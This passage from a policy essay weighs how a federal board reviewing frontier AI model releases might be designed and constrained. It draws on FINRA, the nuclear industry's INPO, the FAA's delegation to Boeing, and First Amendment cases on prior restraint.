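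Courts might also limit what a private body could do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges doubted that a private organisation could use so much government power without supervision. An AI body that refused to let Alder release a model might face the same objection. If Congress then required officials to approve each refusal, the president would regain control.

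**The nuclear operators' institute.** The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better record. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies and grade each plant. Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of all the companies at a meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

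The institute can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither the institute nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had caught the problem in time.

AI developers might find this system hard to copy. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. Alder and Birch, however, compete for the same customers. After the summer's hacking incidents, AI developers may be starting to feel that they share a reputation, as nuclear operators do, but the developers have no regulator like the one that backed the institute.

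**Boeing.** In aviation, industry had too much influence within the official approval system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. It later made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials responsible for reviewing the plane did not know. Faulty sensor readings set off the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee's investigation cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did review work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of those who responded reported undue pressure.

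An AI board could easily end up in the FAA's position. If it had too few testers, it would be tempted to let Alder's employees, or auditors whom Alder paid, do the technical work. It might also approve Alder-3 based on an early version and never learn about a later change. Congress responded to the crashes by having the FAA approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and by forbidding their employers to interfere with them. A law on AI could include both protections from the start.

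The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes splitting the work to limit the industry's influence. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral sources would fund the people who decide what counts as safe, and separate evaluators would do the testing. This would weaken the connection between a company's money and its result, but it would not protect the reviewers from a president, particularly if most of the neutral funding came from the federal budget.

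### Restraints on the power to refuse

Congress can't make a federal board fully independent, but it can make abuse easier to detect and correct. Voluntary federal review currently has few of the same protections:

| Restraint | What a statute could require | Voluntary federal review |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Named tests and a stated level of danger | Officials classify the hacking test |
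| Written reasons | An explanation for every refusal, with secret details removed | Officials don't have to explain a request |
| Fixed terms | Regular turnover, but little protection from firing after *Slaughter* | None for the officials who make requests |
| Court review | An appeal with a short deadline | Available against a formal order, but hardly against a phone call |
| Freedom to refuse | None | Yes in law, though refusal can be costly |

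These restraints work best together. Written reasons restrain a board much less without published criteria, because officials can usually find a reason for their decision. Publication also limits capture, because outsiders can see when the board weakens a test after meeting with a developer. Some details of weapons and hacking tests would have to stay secret, and judges would need to examine those in private.

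The Constitution might also limit the reviewer. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens, are unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Nobody yet knows whether blocking the release of a frontier model would count as a prior restraint.

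In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But people don't read a model's weights to learn what someone thinks, and a board worried about hacking would object to what the model can do. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, largely because of what the program did. A developer publishing open weights probably has a stronger First Amendment claim than one selling access to a service. A board that objected to a chatbot's political statements would face a much stronger First Amendment challenge than one that tested for cyberattack capabilities.

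If courts did treat release as speech, they could still allow some review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before anyone could show them. It held that the censor had to prove its case, decide quickly, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Those requirements could lead a court to strike down a system that made Alder prove its model safe before release. Anthropic's draft bill, which would make the government go to court first, would be much easier to defend. Courts can also allow more restraint when the danger is extreme. In 1979, a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works.

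A review that is called voluntary may still be subject to these rules. A Rhode Island commission in the 1950s and 1960s had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, and it reaffirmed in 2024 that officials may not use threats to suppress speech indirectly. A developer that gave in to a White House request could try the same argument. It would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech and that the request contained a threat. The threat would be difficult to prove if the only evidence was a phone call.
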